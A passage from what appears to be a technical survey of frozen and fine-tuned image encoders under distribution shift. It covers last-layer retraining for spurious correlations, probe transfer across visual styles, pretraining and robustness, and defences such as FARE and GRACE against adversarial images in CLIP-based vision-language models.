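Averaging also failed in one case, CLIP's ResNet-50, where full fine-tuning lost 24.1 points and WiSE-FT lost 29.1. The averaged model was worse than both of the models it came from, which happens when accuracy drops along the line between their weights. For the LAION-2B vision transformer in the third column, moving 90% of the way back to the pretrained weights reduced the loss from 21.6 points to 2.4. Hwang and colleagues found that setting using the test results, so users should not expect averaging to do as well in practice.

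They also looked for the part of the network responsible by comparing the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders with linear CKA. One layer in the sixth block had changed unusually much. Freezing that layer increased the loss from 38.1 points to 50.1, so the layer that changes most is not necessarily the one to freeze.

Stopping training earlier also limits change in the weights, but accuracy on the new task can be a poor guide to when to stop. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tracked six CLIP-type encoders during fine-tuning. In one run on bird photographs, the encoder's ability to match descriptions to species outside the training set peaked around epoch 20, while its accuracy on the training species peaked at epoch 60. Across many runs, encoders that changed more between the two peaks lost more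 performance on the held-out tests.

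## What freezing the encoder does not repair

Freezing an encoder keeps its features from drifting, but a model built on it can still fail under distribution shift. The head may rely on a spurious correlation, in which case it needs balanced training data. New inputs may land in a part of the feature space where the old head gives wrong answers but a different head could give right ones, so the model needs a head fitted to those inputs. Or the features may lack information that the task needs, in which case no head can succeed and the model needs a different encoder. A single accuracy score doesn't show which of these failures has occurred.

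### A head that follows the background

Suppose a frozen encoder gives two features for each photograph of a bird. The bird feature $a$ is $+1$ if the bird looks like a waterbird and $-1$ if it looks like a landbird, and it is right for 90% of images. The background feature $s$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The two kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. If the bird feature's errors don't depend on the background, the best head adds the log-odds of the two features:

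$$a \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + s \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.20\,a + 2.94\,s .$$

The head predicts a waterbird when the total is positive. The background has the larger weight, so the head is right only when the background matches the bird. Its accuracy is 95% on new images from the same source and 0% on waterbirds photographed on land. More training images of the same kind would not help, because these weights are already the best for that distribution.

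If the head is instead trained on balanced data, with half of each kind of bird on each background, the background's log-odds become $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The head is then $2.20\,a$, and its accuracy is 90% on every combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the original distribution falls from 95% to 90%, because the background was a useful cue there.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this repair to deep networks. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), fine-tunes a whole pretrained network on biased data, freezes the encoder, and replaces the head with one trained on a small balanced set. This set contains equal numbers of examples from each group, where a group is a combination of a label and a spurious cue. In Waterbirds, which combines cut-out birds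 with photographs of land or water, the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Kirichenko et al. took balanced subsets from the validation data, fitted ten logistic regressions with a penalty that removes unneeded features, and averaged their weights.

| Task | Spurious cue | Worst group, original head (%) | Worst group, DFR (%) | Average, original head (%) | Average, DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
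| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Sex | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI, relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Social group mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

DFR's worst-group scores are close to those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group and needs group labels for every training example. DFR did slightly better on Waterbirds and CivilComments and slightly worse on the other two tasks. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training data, fell on all four tasks, as it did in the two-feature example.

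The repair works only if the encoder represents both the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on images where the bird type always matched the background. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. So the network had useful bird features, but its head gave them too little weight. It had started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may have supplied many of those features.

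The researchers also trained small networks on dominoes that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new head trained on balanced data could still classify the harder half accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. A strong enough spurious correlation during encoder training can therefore leave the encoder without the features a later repair would need.

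Even when a frozen encoder contains the needed features, a new head may make only limited use of them. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. On images whose shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its head on ImageNet pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on those pictures.

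### Later limits to last-layer retraining

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions in the dataset appear beside a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, while none of the malignant ones do. The researchers created the missing group, malignant lesions with patches, by adding patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

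| Group | Original head (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

The retrained head detected many more of the cancers, but the false alarm rate on benign lesions without patches rose from about 6% to 22%. The original head did about equally badly on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so patches alone can't explain its errors. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, and part of the gain may have come from correcting that imbalance.

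Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch or the edge of the image. A few responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't, and the retrained head still used some of these mixed features. A head can lower the weight on a mixed feature, but it can't separate the two signals unless another feature lets it subtract one of them. The researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

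Last-layer retraining sometimes improves worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data are an unbalanced part of the original training set. This is puzzling because, in the bird example, a second sample with the same 95% match would give the same weights. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the gains come mainly from better group balance in the held-out set. The evidence favoured this explanation over their initial hypothesis that held-out data might counteract neural collapse, in which long training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point. They also found that two recent variants, CB-LLR and AFR, implicitly balance the groups. Anyone who uses last-layer retraining therefore still needs data in which the spurious correlation is weaker, whether or not the method requires group labels.

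### Features that change with the style

Balancing the old data doesn't help if the features mean something different for new inputs. Suppose an encoder records an object's position $p$ and an independent property $q$ with the same variance. For photographs the features are $(p, q)$, so a head that reads the first feature recovers $p$ exactly. For drawings they are $(0.6p - 0.8q,\ 0.8p + 0.6q)$, so the same head gives $0.6p - 0.8q$, which has a correlation of only 0.6 with $p$. The drawings' features still contain all the information about $p$, since a new head with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ recovers it exactly.

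Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found something similar in DINOv3. They generated 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, underwater and Western. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the same 12 numbers set their positions in both styles. They froze the base-size encoder, averaged its patch features, and trained linear probes on half the scenes in one style to predict the positions. They then measured the correlation between predicted and true positions in scenes not used for training.

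| Encoder | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Same network with random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The encoder was the same in both tests, and probes trained in each style show that both sets of features contain the positions. The drop from 0.91 to 0.65 therefore comes from using one style's head on the other style's features. Pretraining's advantage over random weights is about the same within a style (0.41) as across styles (0.42).

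The correlation of 0.65 overstates how well an unadjusted head would do on a new style. The researchers first subtracted each style's average features, which in deployment would require a sample of the new inputs, and correlation ignores errors of scale. They also measured $R^2$, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Using the encoder's single summary vector instead of averaged patches, $R^2$ was 0.91 within a style and as low as −58.8 across styles. Rescaling the predictions with labels from the new style raised the cross-style values to only 0.16 and 0.31, depending on which style the head was trained on. The correlation also depends on how strongly training penalises large weights, and it was 0.57 when the penalty was chosen by cross-validation.

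A larger encoder did not fix the poor transfer between styles. With summary vectors, the small, base and large versions of DINOv3 had cross-style correlations of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.48. Transfer may be poor because positions account for little of the variation in the features. A linear function of the 12 positions explained 28% of the variance of the averaged patch features. A probe can learn weights that cancel the rest of the variation in one style, but those weights may not cancel it in another.

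### Telling misplaced features from missing information

If two inputs with different correct answers have identical features, every head gives them the same answer, so retraining the head cannot fix the error. For example, an encoder trained to recognise objects may discard fine detail that a robot needs to control its movements.

Training a new head on part of a labeled sample from the new domain and testing it on the rest can show whether the encoder lacks the needed information or the old head no longer fits. If the new head does well where the old one did badly, the encoder captured the information. If both do badly, it may not have. One can also check for a spurious correlation by testing the old head on images from the original domain where the suspected cue and the label disagree.

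| Failure | Old head, old images with conflicting cues | Old head, new domain | New head, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Poor | Poor where the cue misleads | Good, if its training data are balanced |
| Misplaced features | Good | Poor | Good |
| Missing information | Good or poor | Poor | Poor |

In the blood-cell study described earlier, the drop in score on an unfamiliar scanner is, by itself, consistent with either misplaced features or missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues cite Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022), who obtained strong results on new domains by training only the last layer on the target domain, so misplaced features were evidently a large part of the problem there.

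A new head may do badly on this test because it has too few labels, so the fair comparison is a head trained on equally few examples from the old domain. A linear head may also miss information that the features hold in nonlinear form. When Kutluozen and colleagues showed DINOv3 drawings of a single face, probes recovered its geometry with correlations of at least 0.98. With two faces in the picture, $R^2$ stayed below about 0.45 for each attribute, even when the probes were trained on such pictures. The encoder may not have recorded which attribute belonged to which face, or a single linear head may have been unable to recover it. It would be sensible to try a head that reads the patches separately before replacing the encoder.

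A successful probe doesn't prove that pretraining supplied the information. With a well-chosen penalty, probes on the summary vector of a randomly initialised DINOv3 reached an $R^2$ of 0.66 for positions, because a large set of random features contains many usable combinations. This matters for claims about what pretraining achieved, but not for someone who only needs a working head.

### Which failures pretraining can prevent

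Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between in-support and out-of-support shifts, also examined which failures pretraining can prevent. They used 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet to set the baseline for effective robustness. They then evaluated 55 models that had other pretraining before full fine-tuning on ImageNet, including one with a billion parameters that was pretrained on two billion image–text pairs. Some were far above the baseline on ImageNet Sketch, but none beat it by more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, which repeats the original data collection. They propose as a rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond its task data but doesn't correct biases in those data.

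Their theoretical argument concerns logistic regression on inputs that span only part of the input space. Starting from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, gradient descent converges to

$$\hat w = w^* + P_\perp w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the training data and $P_\perp w_{\text{init}}$ is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every training input. As in Kumar and colleagues' linear model, training can't change the perpendicular part. In the bird example, the training images vary in both features, so nothing is perpendicular to them. Any initial head ends with the weights 2.20 and 2.94. But if a third feature responds to darkness and is zero in every daytime training image, its weight stays at its initial value, and a good value from pretraining could help at night.

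The theorem treats pretraining only as a choice of initial weights, but pretraining can also improve the features. If the bird feature were right for 98% of images instead of 90%, its weight would be 3.89, and the head's prediction would match the bird feature whenever the two features disagreed. Accuracy would then be 98% on every background. Better pretrained features can therefore reduce reliance on a spurious cue without any balancing. They also raise in-distribution accuracy, so effective robustness may not show the whole benefit.

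The experiments supported the rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues created four shifts from ImageNet and tested two pretrained vision transformers on them. They used full fine-tuning and LP-FT on both models, and also fine-tuned CLIP from a zero-shot head.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tints | Near zero |
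| Class frequency | Half the classes are rare | The common and rare classes change places | Near zero |
| New tint | No tint | Random tints | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

LP-FT had no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the first two shifts. Changing the features less does not stop a model from learning a bias in the task's labels.

To test natural shifts, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from shifted ones, then used its probabilities to pick out shifted images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining raised effective robustness much more on the images unlike ImageNet than on the similar ones, even after the researchers matched the two sets for difficulty. This comparison is limited by the small number of similar images, which made up only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and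 588 of the 30,000 ImageNet-R images. On ImageNetV2, pretraining added little effective robustness in either set. The researchers suggest that ImageNetV2 mainly contains harder examples, which would not require extrapolation.

The study fully fine-tuned all 55 models, so it does not directly measure frozen encoders. But the bird example shows that a head on a frozen encoder can learn the same bias. The pretraining data may also have included images like the shifted ones.

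### Combining pretraining with balanced data

If pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs and balancing helps with spurious correlations, the two should work well together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images from WILDS, where a model must classify images from later years and perform well in every region. Pretraining and DFR each increased effective robustness, and combining them increased it the most. The two methods mostly corrected different images, which supports the idea that they address different failures.

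The researchers also replaced a large biased dataset with a tiny balanced one. They took 32 photographs of women from CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. They used an image-editing model to change blond hair to non-blond and vice versa, and kept both versions of each photograph. The two versions were nearly identical apart from hair colour, so no other attribute predicted the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, while fine-tuning it on all of CelebA gave little effective robustness.

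The small dataset contained no men, so the model had to extrapolate to them. A pretrained model did this better than models trained from scratch, which needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy. Choosing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women, without editing any photographs, also worked, but less well. Editing the images requires knowing which bias to remove, and hair colour is unusually easy to edit.

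### Exceptions to the rule

Pretraining did give some effective robustness against the spurious tint when 90% of training images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this shift as close to out-of-support because so few training images lacked their class's tint. They similarly interpret Tu and colleagues (2020) as showing that pretrained language models handled some spurious correlations better because they learned more from the few counterexamples in the training data.

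Another exception is that limiting how much a model changes can help against dataset bias. A zero-shot head was not trained on the task's biased labels, so it can't have learned their bias. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP from such a head with a low learning rate or for only a few passes, it kept substantial effective robustness even under the spurious tint, though its accuracy was generally lower on both distributions. They add that averaging a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one, as WiSE-FT does, can help for the same reason.

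Pretraining also does not always help with extrapolation. Salman and colleagues (2022), cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, found that a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained sensitive to tennis balls, an ImageNet class that CIFAR-10 lacks. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. In the 2026 tests with two visual styles, pretraining raised CLIP's cross-style correlation only from 0.31 to 0.34. A ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.27 with pretrained weights and 0.46 with random ones, but Kutluozen and colleagues report it separately because its random version used uncalibrated normalisation layers.

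## Frozen encoders and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. For images, researchers usually cap the change to each colour value at a small $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 4/255$, each value can change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person might notice only by looking closely.

An attacker can search for the change that harms a particular model most, while a natural shift, such as a new camera, isn't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $d$ colour values, with weights that all have size $w$. Raising or lowering each value by $\epsilon$ at random typically changes the score by about $\epsilon w\sqrt{d}$, because most of the changes cancel. If each value is instead raised where its weight is positive and lowered where it is negative, the effects add up and the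 score rises by $\epsilon w d$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen change has about 388 times the typical effect of a random one. Deep networks can have the same weakness, even though they aren't linear.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked a large CLIP encoder with its original weights and zero-shot heads. An attack with $\epsilon = 2/255$ reduced its accuracy from 87.9% to 0.0% on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, and its average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%. The encoder's robustness to natural shift gave no protection against this attack.

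### One encoder in many systems

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, take their image features from a frozen CLIP encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same encoder but connect it to different language models through different components.

Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to spoil the captions of either OpenFlamingo or LLaVA, which share an encoder, and then gave them to the other system. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote. LLaVA scored 115.5 on unaltered images and 25.5 on images made against OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo scored 79.7 on unaltered images and 8.3 on images made against LLaVA. An attacker can therefore prepare images on one system and use them against another that shares its encoder. Fine-tuning each system's copy of the encoder may not prevent this, since Ban and Dong (2022)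 designed alterations that carry over from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions.

### Robustness transfer through linear probing

If an encoder already resists attack, a linear head trained on it may inherit the resistance. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, give a sufficient condition. Let $g$ be the frozen encoder and $v_j$ the head's weight vector for class $j$. If the head assigns image $x$ to class $y$, a change $\delta$ cannot alter that prediction as long as

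$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \;\le\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{(v_y - v_j)^\top g(x)}{\|v_y - v_j\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the image's features to the nearest decision boundary. If class $y$ scores 2 points higher than another class and the difference between their weight vectors has length 4, the boundary between the two classes is 0.5 away. An attack that moves the features by less than 0.5 cannot cross that boundary, though a larger move may also be harmless.

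A second theorem concerns the loss instead of the prediction. It uses an adversarial sensitivity score, the average distance that the worst allowed change moves the features:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \|g(x_i + \delta) - g(x_i)\|.$$

For the usual classification loss, an attack raises the average loss on these images by at most $2S\max_j\|v_j\|$. Computing $S$ requires no labels or head, so one can estimate it before training on a new task. A search finds the worst change only approximately, so it may underestimate $S$.

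The bound is also loose. In one experiment it allowed the loss to rise by 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74. Penalising large head weights reduced the rise to 0.46, which is consistent with the theorem. But halving every weight would leave the distance to each decision boundary unchanged, so a smaller rise in loss does not necessarily mean fewer changed predictions.

Nern and colleagues tested two encoders that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on altered images. One was trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes). The sensitivity scores in the table are for the frozen encoders.

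| Encoder | New task | Sensitivity | Probing, clean (%) | Probing, attacked (%) | Fine-tuning, attacked (%) | LP-FT, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 | 56.2 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 7.5 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 | 15.8 | 38.4 | 44.5 |
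| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

Freezing the CIFAR-100 encoder preserved the most robustness on all three tasks but reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, linear probing reached 70.9% on clean images, compared with 94.2% for fine-tuning. The frozen ImageNet encoder did much worse under attack on the two tasks with small images. Its sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues suggest that sensitivity rose because of the shift from ImageNet photographs to small, enlarged images. Robustness learned on one kind of image may therefore not carry over to another, and freezing the encoder then preserves the weakness. The sensitivity score was a useful warning sign for linear probing but did not predict fine-tuning results.

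### FARE

If many systems share a vulnerable encoder, replacing it could protect them all. Mao and colleagues proposed an earlier method, TeCoA, in 2023. It trains CLIP's image encoder to classify altered ImageNet images with a head made from text. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this protects only the relation between the features and ImageNet's class names. The training also ignores the length of the feature vectors, because the head uses cosine similarity, while systems such as LLaVA use the vectors without normalizing them.

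Their alternative, FARE, ignores the labels. It trains the encoder so that an altered image gets the features that the original CLIP gave to the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|g_B(z) - g_{B_0}(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $g_{B_0}$ is the original encoder, $g_B$ is the encoder being trained, and $z$ is any version of $x$ whose colour values differ from those of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. Each training step searches for the $z$ whose features under $g_B$ are furthest from the original encoder's features for $x$, then uses gradient descent to update $g_B$ and reduce that distance.

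With $\epsilon = 0$, FARE's loss is the ordinary squared-distance penalty on model drift. The original CLIP minimizes this penalty at zero but still fails under attack, so FARE's robustness comes from the search over altered images.

The clean image is an allowed choice of $z$, so the same loss also limits how far the clean image's features drift. If the loss on an image is $\eta^2$, the new features of the clean image and of every allowed alteration lie within $\eta$ of the clean image's original features. Existing heads and language models can keep using the encoder because they receive nearly the same vectors as before. For zero-shot heads, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between a clean image and any text changes by at most twice the drift divided by the length of the original feature vector. With a length of 10 and a drift of 0.5, the change is at most 0.1.

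Training took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. The table shows average accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets and LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks. LLaVA's other parts stayed fixed.

| Encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
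| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

When trained at 4/255, the two methods had almost the same zero-shot accuracy under the strongest attack, but FARE was 6.9 points more accurate on clean images. Attacks meant to make LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with FARE trained at 4/255.

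FARE preserves clean accuracy unevenly. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT's satellite images and from 87.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet-R. FARE computed its loss only on ImageNet's training photographs, so a small loss guarantees little about accuracy on satellite images. If many systems adopted the same FARE encoder, it would also become a new shared target. Attacks made directly against it still cut LLaVA's average score from 65.0 to 26.3.

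*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) says FARE overfits less than TeCoA's supervised training, but proposes using text as a guide again. Later papers differ on what to change instead.

### The case for changing only shallow layers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, argue that adversarial training makes useful changes near the input and harmful ones deeper in the network. They replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder one by one with those of a FARE encoder. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, replacing only the layer that reads image patches raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

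The new first layer suppressed fine detail, where small alterations tend to be. The first attention module's output barely varied with its input. The outputs for a plain white image and for random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

On flower photographs, which were not part of the adversarial training, replacing deeper layers gradually lowered both clean and attacked accuracy. Nie and colleagues conclude that the deep layers had overfitted to ImageNet. Their method, R-Adapt, therefore freezes all of CLIP's weights, blurs the input slightly, and mixes a fixed matrix $A$ into the output $h$ of the first attention module:

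$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h .$$

In the simplest version, $A$ is the module's response to a white image. Another version trains $A$ on 2,000 altered images. Across 16 datasets, the trained version scored 67.0% on clean images, compared with 69.8% for the original CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. On images with adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, the trained version scored 57.2% and FARE scored 52.8%.

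The scores under attack should be read with caution. FARE lost only 3.4 points under attack in Nie and colleagues' tests, but 28.7 points at the same attack strength in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. The attacks may also have been less effective against the defended models. For instance, adversarial images made against the original CLIP barely affected LLaVA's captions once LLaVA used a FARE encoder. If Nie and colleagues' attacks had the same weakness, replacing the first layers could have raised accuracy simply because the attacks no longer suited the changed model. The results on clean images don't depend on the attack, so they are stronger evidence for leaving the deep layers unchanged.

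### The case for keeping the pretraining loss

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models*, instead blame the choice of training data and loss. They extend FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with its original image–text matching loss, to altered images. Their version, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned images from the web. It alters the images in each batch to make the matching loss as large as possible, then trains the image encoder to match them to their captions while the text encoder stays frozen.

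On 14 datasets at $\epsilon = 1/255$, the full AdvFLYP method averaged 38.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 33.0% for TeCoA and 22.1% for FARE. But FARE was the most accurate defended model on clean images, at 59.5% versus 55.8% for AdvFLYP. The better method therefore depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

The loss alone does not explain AdvFLYP's gain. Applying FLYP to altered ImageNet images with captions made from class names did no better than earlier methods. Using richer, generated captions for the ImageNet images helped, but less than using web data. AdvFLYP also lowered average clean accuracy on four naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, from 41.9% for the original CLIP to 33.3%.

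The full method also includes a penalty that keeps the features of altered images close to both the original encoder's features for the same altered images and the current encoder's features for the clean ones. Adding only this penalty to the basic method raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% but barely affected accuracy under attack, which rose from 34.9% to 35.0%. A separate penalty on the model's output probabilities raised accuracy under attack to 37.4% and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

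### GRACE and whether anchoring is enough

Anchoring to a pretrained model does not by itself give adversarial robustness, although it can limit the downsides of adversarial training. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP encoder on ImageNet with several methods. WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, moved the weights by 8% of their overall size, and their own method, GRACE, moved them by 9%. On attacked ImageNet images, WiSE-FT scored 0.0% and GRACE 25.4%. FLYP and two methods that restrict changes to the weights also scored 0.0%, although they averaged about 56% to 57% accuracy across three natural shifts.

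GRACE trains low-rank adapters on a frozen encoder, which limits how much training can change the model. It also trains on altered images while perturbing the adapted weights, so that small changes to either do not greatly increase the loss. Finally, it takes three feature vectors for each image, one from the clean image, one from the image under attack and one from the model with perturbed weights, and penalises the volume of the box they span.

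Chopra and colleagues report gains of 10.8 points in ID accuracy and 13.5 points in adversarial accuracy. They also report OOD accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 57.4% for zero-shot CLIP. These figures come from different tests and use different baselines, which the table lists separately.

| Test | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
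| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| Three shifted versions of ImageNet | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| Eight other datasets | 59.3 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus, no attack | 35.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 |

The 10.8-point gain is over zero-shot CLIP, and full fine-tuning gained slightly more. The OOD figure is an average of the third and fourth rows, so it doesn't show that accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 68.8% to 58.5%, which a gain on ImageNetV2 partly offset.

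The 13.5-point gain over full fine-tuning is in an average that combines three scores on attacked images with the scores on unattacked images in the last row, where GRACE lost accuracy. The published average for full fine-tuning is 8.95%, but the formula that reproduces the other averages gives 6.45% when applied to the individual scores for full fine-tuning. Using 6.45% would raise the gain to 16.0 points.

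In tests of the separate components, nearly all of the gain in adversarial robustness came from adversarial training with weight perturbations. Adapters alone had an average adversarial score of 8.2% and an OOD accuracy of 55.0%. Adding only the volume penalty gave 8.6% and 56.5%, while adding only the adversarial training gave 22.2% and 54.0%. The full method reached 22.4% and 57.0%. The volume penalty may do little against attacks because the volume is zero whenever two of the three vectors coincide, however far the attack has moved the third.

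## Evidence across image domains

Researchers usually test whether a model generalizes to new kinds of images with the leave-one-domain-out protocol. PACS has four domains, so they train four models, each on a different set of three domains, test each model on the domain left out, and average the four accuracies. OfficeHome has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 classes, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. DomainNet has about 587,000 images in 345 classes and six domains, including infographics and quick line drawings.

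Researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate without looking at the test domain, or the domain is no longer unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, applied this rule to many methods, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. No specialised method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average.

Stronger encoders made the choice of method matter more. The table gives accuracies for CLIP vision transformers of the same size and adds TerraIncognita, camera-trap photographs in which each domain is a location. The middle rows come from Cha and colleagues' paper on MIRO, the anchoring method described earlier. The other two come from *CLIPood* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), whose method fine-tunes the image encoder and averages its weights with those of the original model.

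| Method | PACS (%) | OfficeHome (%) | DomainNet (%) | TerraIncognita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, text-built head | 96.2 | 82.0 | 57.5 | 33.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.4 | 66.4 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| MIRO | 95.6 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| CLIPood | 97.3 | 87.0 | 63.5 | 60.4 |

On the first three datasets, CLIP with no further training did about as well as MIRO and far better than full fine-tuning. On the camera traps, it did about as badly as full fine-tuning, and both anchored methods scored more than 18 points higher. Full fine-tuning's low scores may be partly due to its settings, since Hwang and colleagues later found that it harms CLIP encoders much less at a lower learning rate. More recent anchoring methods, including DCCL and the text-anchored bottleneck, have also been reported to outperform earlier ones under this protocol.

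PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet mostly vary the style of familiar objects, which suits an encoder pretrained on captioned web images. Applied tasks often depend on distinctions that rarely appear in captions.

### Detecting generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images face a new domain whenever a company releases a new generator. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) trained linear heads on 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from one generator, Latent Diffusion, then tested the heads on images from ten commercial generators. The head on the largest DINOv3 encoder, which was kept frozen, was 87.5% accurate.

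Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller DINOv3 encoder on 360,000 real images and 360,000 from Latent Diffusion to test whether more training would help. It made almost no difference: the frozen encoder scored 75.03%, and the fine-tuned one scored between 74.49% and 75.09% over ten passes through the data. Because all the generated images came from one source, fine-tuning on images from many generators might still do better. They also fitted a new linear head to the fine-tuned features, which would hide any damage that a new head can undo.

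The paper's second comparison, presented as evidence against fine-tuning, is weak evidence about the effect of freezing. Frozen CLIP scored 55.9%, while UniverFD, an earlier detector built on CLIP, scored 49.6%. But the paper lists UniverFD as having only about 1,500 trainable parameters, far too few for a fine-tuned encoder. The two detectors seem to differ in their heads and training data.

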